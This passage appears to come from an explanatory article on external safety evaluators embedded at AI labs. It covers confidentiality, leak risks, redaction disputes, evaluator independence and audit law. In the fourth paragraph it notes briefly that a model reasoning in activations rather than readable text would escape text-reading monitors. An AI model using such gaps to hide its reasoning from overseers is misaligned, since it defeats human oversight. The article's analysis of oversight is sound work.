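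Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Before it named its assessors, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make interviews less useful.

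### Leaks, secrecy and independence

Providers worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Stolen weights would be worse, because whoever had them could run the model without the provider's safeguards. Providers also have ordinary reasons to keep customer data and legal advice confidential. Some companies have argued that deeper access is unnecessary. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

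Other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices for auditors who need full access to a model. They add that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. OpenAI has adopted several of these ideas, including a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

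These measures make theft less likely, but they don't determine what an evaluator may publish. NDTV reports that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks. Model architecture, which Anthropic doesn't share with METR, could become an example. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in activations instead of readable text, a monitor that reads the text would miss more, and the design itself would be evidence about safety.

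METR's right to dispute redactions publicly is a partial remedy, because readers learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure while companies choose them. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it needs the companies' permission to do that work, and they have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group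 of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a possible model for a legal duty, requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, bars an auditor from serving more than ten years in a row, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so if a provider withholds evidence, the evaluator can report that it is missing but the provider doesn't have to supply it. Under a law that presumed non-compliance, the second of Cen and Alur's two tests, the missing evidence would count against the provider.
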